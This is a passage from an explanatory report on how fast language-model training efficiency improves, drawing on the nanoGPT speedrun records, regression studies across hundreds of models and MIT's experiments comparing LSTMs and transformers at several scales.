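Fall in the compute requirement: 10 / 0.73 = 13.7

Rise in hardware efficiency: 15.0 / 13.7 = 1.10

Utilization, estimated with the 6ND rule, rose only from 35% to 38%, so the lower compute requirement accounts for 97% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

A fixed machine is useful because contestants don't have to separate their own improvements from the effects of changing chips. According to Ecosyste.ms, the original program took 90 minutes on eight A100s. An H100's peak is 3.2 times an A100's, but the program ran only twice as fast on H100s, so its utilization fell from 55% to 35%.

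Software mattered more in later records. Between May 2025 and the last entries before the 39.9-second record, the time fell from 180.8 to 67.6 seconds, a factor of 2.7. Records whose descriptions mention only faster software gave a combined speedup of about 1.2, or a fifth of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Software's true share is probably higher, because many other records combined software improvements with changes to the model. AI systems did some of the software work. *Aster* (2026) describes one that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, to load memory better and avoid repeated calculations.

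Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that optimizations for a particular machine always have a ceiling. Here, raising utilization from 35% to 100% would give a 2.9-fold speedup, and doubling the machine's peak speed with 8-bit numbers would raise the ceiling to 5.7-fold. The total speedup, to 6.7 seconds, is 403-fold, so the model's arithmetic must have fallen at least 70-fold.

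### What individual records changed

| Record | Date | Time | Speed-up | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 1.26 | Muon optimizer |
| 5 | October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 1.47 | Changes to the architecture |
| 12 | November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 1.43 | Longer passages and a new attention kernel |
| 19 | January 2025 | 3.4 to 3.14 minutes | 1.08 | 8-bit output layer |
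| Latest | October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 5.95 | N-gram hints |

Muon, an optimizer, is the contest's best-known product. Optimizers set how far each parameter moves after a batch. The usual optimizer, Adam, scales each parameter's step separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. The update to a matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and S holds the size of the update in each. Muon keeps the directions but makes the sizes roughly equal, so that a few large ones don't dominate.

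Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no size exceeds 1, then repeats a short calculation five times. Each round turns a size s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 come out as 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70. An exact method would make them all 1, but Jordan and colleagues found that the variation hardly matters. They report that a model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, for less than 2% more time. This mainly lowers the compute requirement. The optimizer's extra arithmetic slightly lowers utilization, because MFU counts only the model's arithmetic. Record 6 recovered some of that time by sharing the extra work among the eight chips.

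Record 5 replaced the function applied inside each layer with a simpler one (zero for negative inputs, the square for positive ones), rescaled the vectors that attention compares, and started some parameters at zero. These changes help the model learn from fewer tokens. The record also padded the table of token vectors with unused entries, which improves hardware efficiency by making the matrix a more convenient size for the chip. The record's single time therefore combines the gain from needing fewer tokens with the gain in hardware efficiency.

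Record 12 is even harder to classify. It lengthened the passages from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000, using attention software that can skip pairs of tokens the model doesn't need to compare. The longer context can improve predictions, which lowers the compute requirement. Skipping pairs also saves arithmetic, but the 6ND rule leaves out attention, so the saving looks like better utilization in a count based on that rule.

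Record 19 computed the model's output layer in 8-bit precision, which was faster but less exact. If a change like this makes each training step 5% faster but the run needs 2% more steps, hardware efficiency (measured against the 16-bit peak) rises by 5%, algorithmic efficiency falls by 2%, and the run finishes about 3% sooner.

The loss of precision caused a problem in 2025. While retiming record 21, Jordan changed the constants that convert numbers to 8 bits. Later tests showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281, slightly above the target. These records had changed only the software, so the rules had not required a statistical test. Jordan blamed the new constants and let the records stand.

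The difference of 0.001 in loss corresponded to about as much training time as the records saved. Three Yale students measured a later version of the program for *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) and found that removing 30 of its 1,480 steps raised the loss by 0.0038. At that rate, 0.001 corresponds to about half a percent of the training time, or nearly one second in mid-2025. Records 23 and 24 each saved about 0.7 seconds.

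The students' own record, from May 2026, reduced the compute requirement about three times as much as the hardware requirement. They added an adjustable correction that removes the part of attention's output that repeats what the token already contains. The model then reached the target in 1,450 steps instead of 1,480, a 2.0% reduction. But the correction made each step 1.4% slower, so the time fell by only 0.7%, from 80.4 to 79.8 seconds on their development machine.

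### Hints from a lookup table

The largest gain in the contest came from the machine's mostly idle CPUs, which the six factors don't count. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence, or n-gram, in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The effect is greatest on text that a model would otherwise have had little chance to learn. On some passages that appear one to five times in the table's source text, including one from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss is 0.03 to 0.19. But most of the total gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

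The lookup table covers 37 billion tokens of text, about 50 times as many as the record model of early 2025 trained on. Training compute normally reflects the amount of data, but this text affects the predictions without passing through the model in training. The time is still a fair measure of what the machine needs to reach a loss of 3.28, but a much less convincing measure of progress in training neural networks. It's also unclear how much a lookup table would help a large model, which can memorize more of its training text.

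### Diminishing returns, until 2026

The early records brought larger gains than the later ones. Straight-line fits to the logarithms of time and record number k in the project's table give a time proportional to k^−0.80 for the first 11 records and k^−0.54 for records 12 to 41. Doubling the number of records cuts the time by 43% at the first rate and 31% at the second.

Progress was also uneven over time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again.

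The second curve gives a time of about 94 seconds after 81 records, and the actual time was 81.8. The pattern broke down soon afterwards. One entry cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds by combining a new optimizer, a shallower model, more 8-bit arithmetic and several other changes, and Brunborg's hints followed. A curve fitted to record numbers is not a very firm basis for a forecast, because contestants decide how many changes to put into one record.

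Even without the hints, the hardware requirement fell by a factor of at least 5.7 a year. The estimate for retraining GPT-3 was a factor of 4.5 a year, including the effect of better data.

### The search behind the records

The table of records leaves out failed attempts. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes, and about a third of their ideas failed at the first test run. The final comparison, which confirmed that their successful change saved about half a second, took 30 runs and 40 minutes of machine time, almost as long as Karpathy's original training run.

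AI agents also search at length. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest that covers only the optimizer and counts training steps. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days.

A run this short, with a target this narrow, can also select the wrong methods. The students found that several optimizers failed because they rely on slow averages, which need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, so those optimizers might do better in a longer run. Some successful entries improved only the final test. One saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible continuations when calculating the validation loss, which didn't improve the training method.

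### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

Jordan and colleagues concede that some of the methods probably won't work at larger scales. They also run a second track for a model of about 350 million parameters, with a target loss of 2.92. The first record on that track used a scaled-up version of the small model's recipe and cut training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold gain. The small model's gain at that point was 15-fold, so most of it carried over. A later record removed the 8-bit output layer, among other changes.

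Jordan and colleagues tested the October 2024 recipe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag cost $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, that month's recipe had been 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the original. The measures differ, but both tests suggest that larger models keep much of the gain, though not all of it. Moonshot AI has used Muon at a much larger scale to train Kimi K2, one of the largest open models.

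Karpathy has since used many of the speedrun's improvements in nanochat, his program for training small chatbots. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that a model trained with nanochat for 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73, beats the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in the seven years since OpenAI's original run. Byrnes guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data. The speedrun's rules hold the data fixed, so they exclude the largest of these factors.

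Byrnes also guesses that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, but the speedrun's compute requirement fell 13.7-fold in eight months. Some of the difference probably comes from methods that work less well at scale, and some from a starting point that was easy to improve on. The second record was 1.43 times faster than Karpathy's original, with little more than a better learning rate and a newer way of encoding each token's position.

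## Statistical estimates across many models and developers

In the GPT-2 speedrun, contestants repeatedly train one small model to reduce its training time. Doing that for every large model would cost too much, so most estimates of efficiency growth come from statistical analysis of published results. This analysis requires each model's training compute, performance and release date. By most estimates, the compute needed to reach a given performance falls several-fold a year, but estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

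### A scaling law with a date in it

*Algorithmic progress in language models* set the pattern for this work in 2024. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and lets each parameter and each training token count for more as the years pass. A model published in year Y, with N parameters and D tokens, has an effective size and an effective amount of data of

N_eff = N · e^(g_N(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(g_D(Y − Y₀)).

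Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates to estimate. The loss follows from the usual formula with the effective quantities put in:

L = L₀ + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β.

Suppose a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The only difference between them in the formula is the date, so the lower loss raises the fitted value of g_N or g_D. This doesn't require knowing what the developers changed. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a fixed loss shrinks at the same rate.

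The dataset has more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, with results on three standard collections of text. About 231 had all the necessary data, and the main analysis uses at most three from any one paper. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute requirement halves every 6.1 months (90% interval: 3.3 to 11.3). Across versions, the median halving time is 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5. At the median rate, the requirement falls threefold each year, and the interval corresponds to yearly falls from 1.4-fold to about 130-fold.

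The first of two ways to split progress between compute and algorithms is to extrapolate their trends. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, efficiency improved 22,000-fold, while the compute used in training grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute and efficiency for 42%. The paper warns that its data don't directly show an efficiency gain as large as 22,000-fold.

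The second method measures how much each factor lowered the loss itself. It uses Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. On this measure, compute accounts for 60–95% of the improvement. Efficiency accounts for 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, but only 7% from an early transformer (2018) to GPT-3. The later starting point leaves out the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and its successors. By the paper's estimate, that switch alone gave a 9.6-fold gain.

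Compute and algorithms also improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect attributed to the date includes anything else that changed with time, such as better training text and more favourable ways of running the tests.

### Following the cheapest model

A simpler method fixes a level of capability and finds the least compute that any model had needed to reach it by each date. Plotted over time with compute on a logarithmic scale, the record models form a falling line whose slope gives the yearly efficiency gain. This method needs no scaling law, but each line has only a handful of points.

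Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, gives an extreme example in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall 244-million-fold in a year. It is much more likely that Grok 4 was inefficient for its time.

Medians over many capability levels give more plausible estimates. The review lists two such analyses, with central estimates of 10-fold and 16-fold efficiency gains per year. They mostly measure how fast developers catch up with existing models, and efficiency at the frontier may well improve more slowly.

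### Newer estimates and their range

It is hard to measure progress with one benchmark for long, because benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

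They then assumed that capability K depends on compute as

K = k · ln C + b,

where k measures what extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because Meta used much the same recipe for every size in a family. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

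The estimated gain depends heavily on k. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20 times a year. A lower k means that added compute improves models less, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

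In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. At that exponent, this would require effective compute to grow 13.7-fold a year. Actual compute grew 4.17-fold a year, which leaves 3.3-fold yearly growth in efficiency, close to the 3.5 they report.

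The most recent figure is lower, at about 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli (2026) obtained it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by pooling four estimates, but the main one concerns the compute needed to run a trained model at a fixed score, while the other three concern training.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says his guess might change from day to day. It is higher than most of the other estimates because it includes post-training, for which there is very little public data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

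The last column of the table shows what each central rate implies if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Efficiency's share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.4–130 | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 53% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2–40 | 44% |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 36% |
| Anson Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | 59% |

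The central shares are much closer together than the rates, and they fit the roughly even split from the GPT-3 retraining estimate. Ho points out, though, that at the high-end rate of 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The designs of the two models don't look different enough to explain that. He suspects that better data and a few changes that help more at larger scales are part of the explanation.

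### When some developers have better methods

The 2024 model has one further assumption, which is that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can bias the rate. Consider only the effect of data, and let ε stand for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that year:

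ln L = constant − β · ln D − β_year · Y − β · ε.

The rate of progress is β_year/β. Nobody observes ε, so the fit leaves it out. This would not bias the estimate if ε were unrelated to the amount of data, but developers choose how much data to use based partly on how well their methods work.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes the effect of their skill to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. But developers with better methods might instead use less data because they can compete without as much. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes of the real models, with true progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and skill produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced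 93%.

He compared two values of β as a hint about the real direction. Experiments with fixed methods give about 0.37, while the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means the paper overstated the growth rate about ninefold, so a gain of 3 times a year would become 1.13 times. Ho called the criticism potentially "quite devastating".

The ninefold figure is much less convincing than the general argument. The 0.37 describes how fast the data penalty shrinks, and this penalty is added to a floor, the loss that no training can remove. The preferred version of the 2024 model has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, most of which can't fall. For Chinchilla, the refitted scaling law implies that 1% more data lowers the data penalty by 0.37% but the whole loss by only 0.014%. Leaving out the floor should therefore shrink β and β_year together and barely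 change their ratio. Including a floor also hardly changed the doubling times reported in the 2024 paper. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass. Unequal methods could still bias the rate a lot, but nobody knows by how much or in which direction.

### Compute, developers and individual models in 809 releases

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) deal with part of this problem by estimating each major developer's efficiency separately. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. They estimated compute as 6ND and measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, after correcting for lucky guesses. They left out reasoning models because their data didn't cover the compute these models use while answering.

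For a score y, they fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50% and 1 at 73%. There are three periods of nine to twelve months each. Ten major developers each have their own term, and all other developers are divided into three groups. The remainder is what is specific to a single model.

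Each term converts into a compute multiplier. Multiplying compute by ten raises the log-odds by 0.789, and moving from the first period to the last raises them by 0.692. That move therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5.

| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| Actual compute, best-scoring models of the first and last periods | about 5,000 |
| Actual compute, 95th against 5th percentile of models | 1,321 |
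| Shared progress, first to last period | 7.5 |
| Developer efficiency, highest against small developers | 61 |
| Individual models, 90th against 10th percentile | 41 |

The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress averaged about 3.5 times a year, in line with the other estimates. But progress was uneven, since the multiplier had already reached 7.8 in the middle period, around early 2024, and was no higher afterwards.

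Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used the same leaderboard to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute, then checked whether it still held for later models. Between mid-2024 and March 2025, that score hardly changed on MMLU-Pro but kept rising on competition mathematics. Mertens and colleagues also measured more shared progress in mathematics, 11-fold compared with 7.5-fold. A yearly rate from either dataset therefore depends a good deal on the test and the dates.

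The 61-fold gap is between the most efficient major developers, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the small developers as a group, and it mostly concerns smaller models. DeepSeek's advantage over the same group was only 2.3-fold, and the largest gap among the ten major developers was about 27-fold. OpenAI's estimated advantage was about tenfold, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had none. "Secret sauce" here includes good data and help from larger models as well as better algorithms, so part of it may be compute that the developer spent on another model.

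The 41-fold spread remains after allowing for compute, period and developer, so two models from one company in the same period can differ this much. Some of the spread must come from fine-tuning. The leaderboard contains 770 models built on 211 base models, and a variant tuned for conversation may do worse on exam questions than other variants of the same base model. Errors in the compute estimates also contribute to the spread. Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across the 809 models, and 47% is particular to individual models.

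### The evidence that compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while efficiency matters more for smaller models. The table breaks down two changes in log-odds. The first is the rise in the best score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the change between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest models from major developers to pass 15%.

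| Contribution | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the fit predicts for its compute. In the second column, Nvidia needed about a fiftieth of the compute that Google had used for a slightly higher score. Shared progress and developer efficiency contributed about equally to that reduction.

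The frontier result relies on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so the researchers used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's largest estimate, which is for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, frontier compute grew about 630-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and its contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.2.

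The researchers recognized the uncertainty and repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates for proprietary models. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model, and compute still makes the largest contribution, 1.5. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3's compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a calculation that uses all the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. With only active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and this increase contributes only about 0.5 of a total rise of 1.8. (The paper's table gives the total as 2.5, but the total calculated from the two scores is 1.8.) The 0.5 is approximate because a full correction would also change the fitted slope. Even so, the repeated analysis no longer supports the conclusion that compute contributes the most.

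The slope is uncertain too. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by only 0.467. At that slope, even the 5,000-fold increase contributes only 1.7 of the 2.5. Shared progress is estimated at 51-fold for that group, compared with 7.5-fold for the full sample. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with k. One cause could be overstated compute for the largest models, which would make compute look less useful.

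### Why the split is not even here

The retraining estimate starts from GPT-3, and one of its gains came from correcting that model's shortage of training data. The regression starts from Llama 2 70B, whose developer had already made that correction, since the model had about 27 tokens per parameter by the 6ND rule. The regression also measures compute, so it leaves out gains from using the chips better, which added seven or eight percentage points to efficiency's share in the retraining estimate.

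The increase in compute is also unusually large. Llama 2 70B is the best model in the first period only because the data for that period lack GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and trained with about 26 times the compute. Much of the 5,000-fold increase therefore reflects the gap between an open model and the largest closed ones. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased only about 14-fold in the 20 months between the periods' midpoints. Shared progress of 7.5-fold would then make up 44% of the growth, close to an even split.

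The period an estimate covers matters because of post-training. The forecaster Eli Lifland puts software's share of progress at 55%, while Epoch AI's website gave 35%. Anson Ho informally suggested a higher figure than the website's, about 50%, because of improvements after pre-training. The regression leaves out most of those improvements. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress appeared less dependent on compute when they added ten reasoning models, though compute remained the largest factor.

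The date also captures different improvements in each analysis. In the 2024 model, it captures every improvement other than more parameters or tokens. In the regression with developer terms, it captures only what developers gained on average. OpenAI's unpublished methods, the largest single gain in the retraining estimate, would be counted there under the developer or the individual model instead of the date.

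An improvement that helps large models more than small ones can be credited to compute instead of efficiency, because it makes performance rise more steeply with compute. Mertens and colleagues found that this slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the margin of error was wider than the change. Published results alone can't show whether such gains are large, so researchers at MIT reran old and new algorithms at several scales.

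## Rerunning old and new algorithms: the MIT experiments

Some improvements in training methods save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. Experiments at MIT suggest that two such improvements account for most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 statistical study had estimated from published results. They trained small models with old and new methods and found less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest appears only when they extrapolate to much larger runs.

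### Removing one improvement at a time

The team began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a modern model with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The model had 3.6 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 used 200 million times as much. The team compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

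| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simplified rescaling (RMSNorm) | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

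These gains don't multiply. The team also built a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to older versions at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. The team compared the modern transformer with an LSTM as well, which reads tokens one at a time while keeping a running memory and was the leading type of language network before the transformer. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

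Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model are suited to one another. By analogy, a modern car with a Model T engine might be worse than the original Model T, so comparing it with an intact modern car would exaggerate the value of the modern engine. The result is a reason for caution about estimates that multiply gains from separate papers. The GPT-3 retraining estimate did this, although its forecaster tried to allow for overlap.

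The team took three further gains from the literature: 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold gain, these give about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

### LSTMs and transformers at several scales

To look for the missing gain, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on C4, a public collection of web text. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. Each family had its own tuned learning rates. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s. The best results at each level of compute fit these curves:

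Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training could remove. The transformer's advantage at a given level of compute, C, is the compute an LSTM would need to match its loss, divided by C. Because the exponents differ, this ratio grows with scale, in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Ten times the compute raises the advantage about 2.4-fold.

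Epoch AI reports that, in the first version of the results, the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The team later revised these figures to 7.9-fold and 29-fold at roughly the same scales. A gain that varies with the amount of compute in this way is called scale-dependent.

The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the steeper slope came almost entirely from switching from the LSTM to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the later refinements as scale-independent. That is reasonable within the range they tested, but a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would roughly double the modern transformer's advantage over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

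The result also depends on how well the LSTM was set up. The team found that two layers did worse than one, and that dropout, a standard technique in older LSTMs, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They concede that LSTMs have had much less tuning than transformers and that better settings might narrow the gap. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens. The 2020 scaling laws paper attributed much of the transformer's advantage to its use of long passages, so longer ones might have widened the gap.

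A newer recurrent network might not fall behind transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, outperforms them at the same training compute. But the original LSTM is the right baseline for measuring progress since 2012.

### From small experiments to the 2023 frontier

The second scale-dependent change is Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. Assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct, the team calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 recommendations instead. They didn't train models to measure this. By their formula, the waste is negligible around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the compute multiplier rises to 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

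Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs. This may help explain why it lasted two years.

The revised paper extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the compute frontier in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
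| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 balance | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The calculation that gives a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla's rebalancing uses the law's original constants. The refitted constants reduce that gain to about 2.4-fold. The total gain doesn't change, because the fitted curve already describes well-balanced transformers and the team only divided its advantage into two parts. The transformer's share therefore rises to 78%.

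The total is much less certain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below 1.3 × 10²². The extrapolation for LSTMs goes even further, because it estimates how much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer. By these figures, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4 used and more than a hundred million times the largest LSTM run in the experiments.

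Small errors in the slopes therefore change the total a lot. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total on a logarithmic scale, so that finding is fairly robust.

The published totals have changed too. Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930-fold for 2012–2023 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Tadepalli splits this into 2,700-fold from scale-dependent changes and 2.6-fold from the rest. The revised total is about half of the 6,930-fold figure, and the 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times as large as the revised total.

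An earlier figure of 21,400-fold covers a different period from the 22,000, though the two are nearly equal. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a linkpost summary from MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the experiments, shows that the first version also extrapolated to the 2025 frontier, which it put at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 21,400 is the figure for that later date.

### What happens to the six factors

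The six-factor product treats algorithmic efficiency, a, as a number. If the gain depends on scale, a becomes a function of compute:

E = C · a(C) · d.

The product still gives the right total, as long as *a* is measured at the compute actually used. But there is no longer one correct way to divide the total between algorithms and compute.

Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, with no change in data quality. Using the first version's figures and the LSTM as the baseline, effective compute rises 780-fold, from 10¹⁵ to 26 × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 7.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

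If the developer changes the algorithm first, the transformer brings a 6.3-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the additional compute accounts for the remaining 124-fold. If the developer increases compute first, the LSTM gains 30-fold, and switching to the transformer at the larger scale brings a further 26-fold gain. Algorithms therefore explain 28% of the total gain in the first calculation and 49% in the second, even though the two models are the same.

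| Way of counting | Algorithm | Compute | Interaction | Shares (algorithm / compute / interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 6.3 | 124 | | 28% / 72% |
| Compute first | 26 | 30 | | 49% / 51% |
| Average of the two orders | 12.8 | 61 | | 38% / 62% |
| Interaction kept separate | 6.3 | 30 | 4.1 | 28% / 51% / 21% |

With the revised 7.9 and 29, the algorithm's share would be 31% or 50%.

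The third row takes the geometric mean of the two results for each factor, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. This is the Shapley method that the 2024 study used to divide improvements in loss. It gives one pair of shares that add up to 100% and doesn't favour either order. But the transformer's mean gain of 12.8-fold doesn't correspond to any actual choice. A developer limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP would have gained 6.3-fold from the transformer, and one at 3 × 10¹⁶ would have gained 26-fold.

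Keeping the interaction separate is more informative. Better algorithms alone would have achieved a 6.3-fold gain, and more compute alone a 30-fold gain. The remaining 4.1-fold gain needed both. With all six factors, however, there are 57 possible interactions and 720 orders in which to count the factors, so averaging is more practical for a summary.

Even the 780-fold figure depends on the choice of baseline. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP performs about as well as a transformer trained with 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Measured in transformer compute, the move to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP is therefore only a 110-fold increase. The logarithmic shares stay the same, because changing the baseline shrinks every factor in the total by raising it to the same power.

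The choice of baseline can also create the appearance of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods, including mixtures of experts. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year because each new model is larger, but their gain over dense transformers stays at 2-fold.

Byrnes uses similar reasoning to dispute the rapid rate of progress estimated in the 2024 study. A reader objected that if later models were no better than earlier ones at the same compute, the study's fit should show no progress. The objection is right in principle, but the effects of compute and date are barely separable in the data.

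### If compute stopped growing

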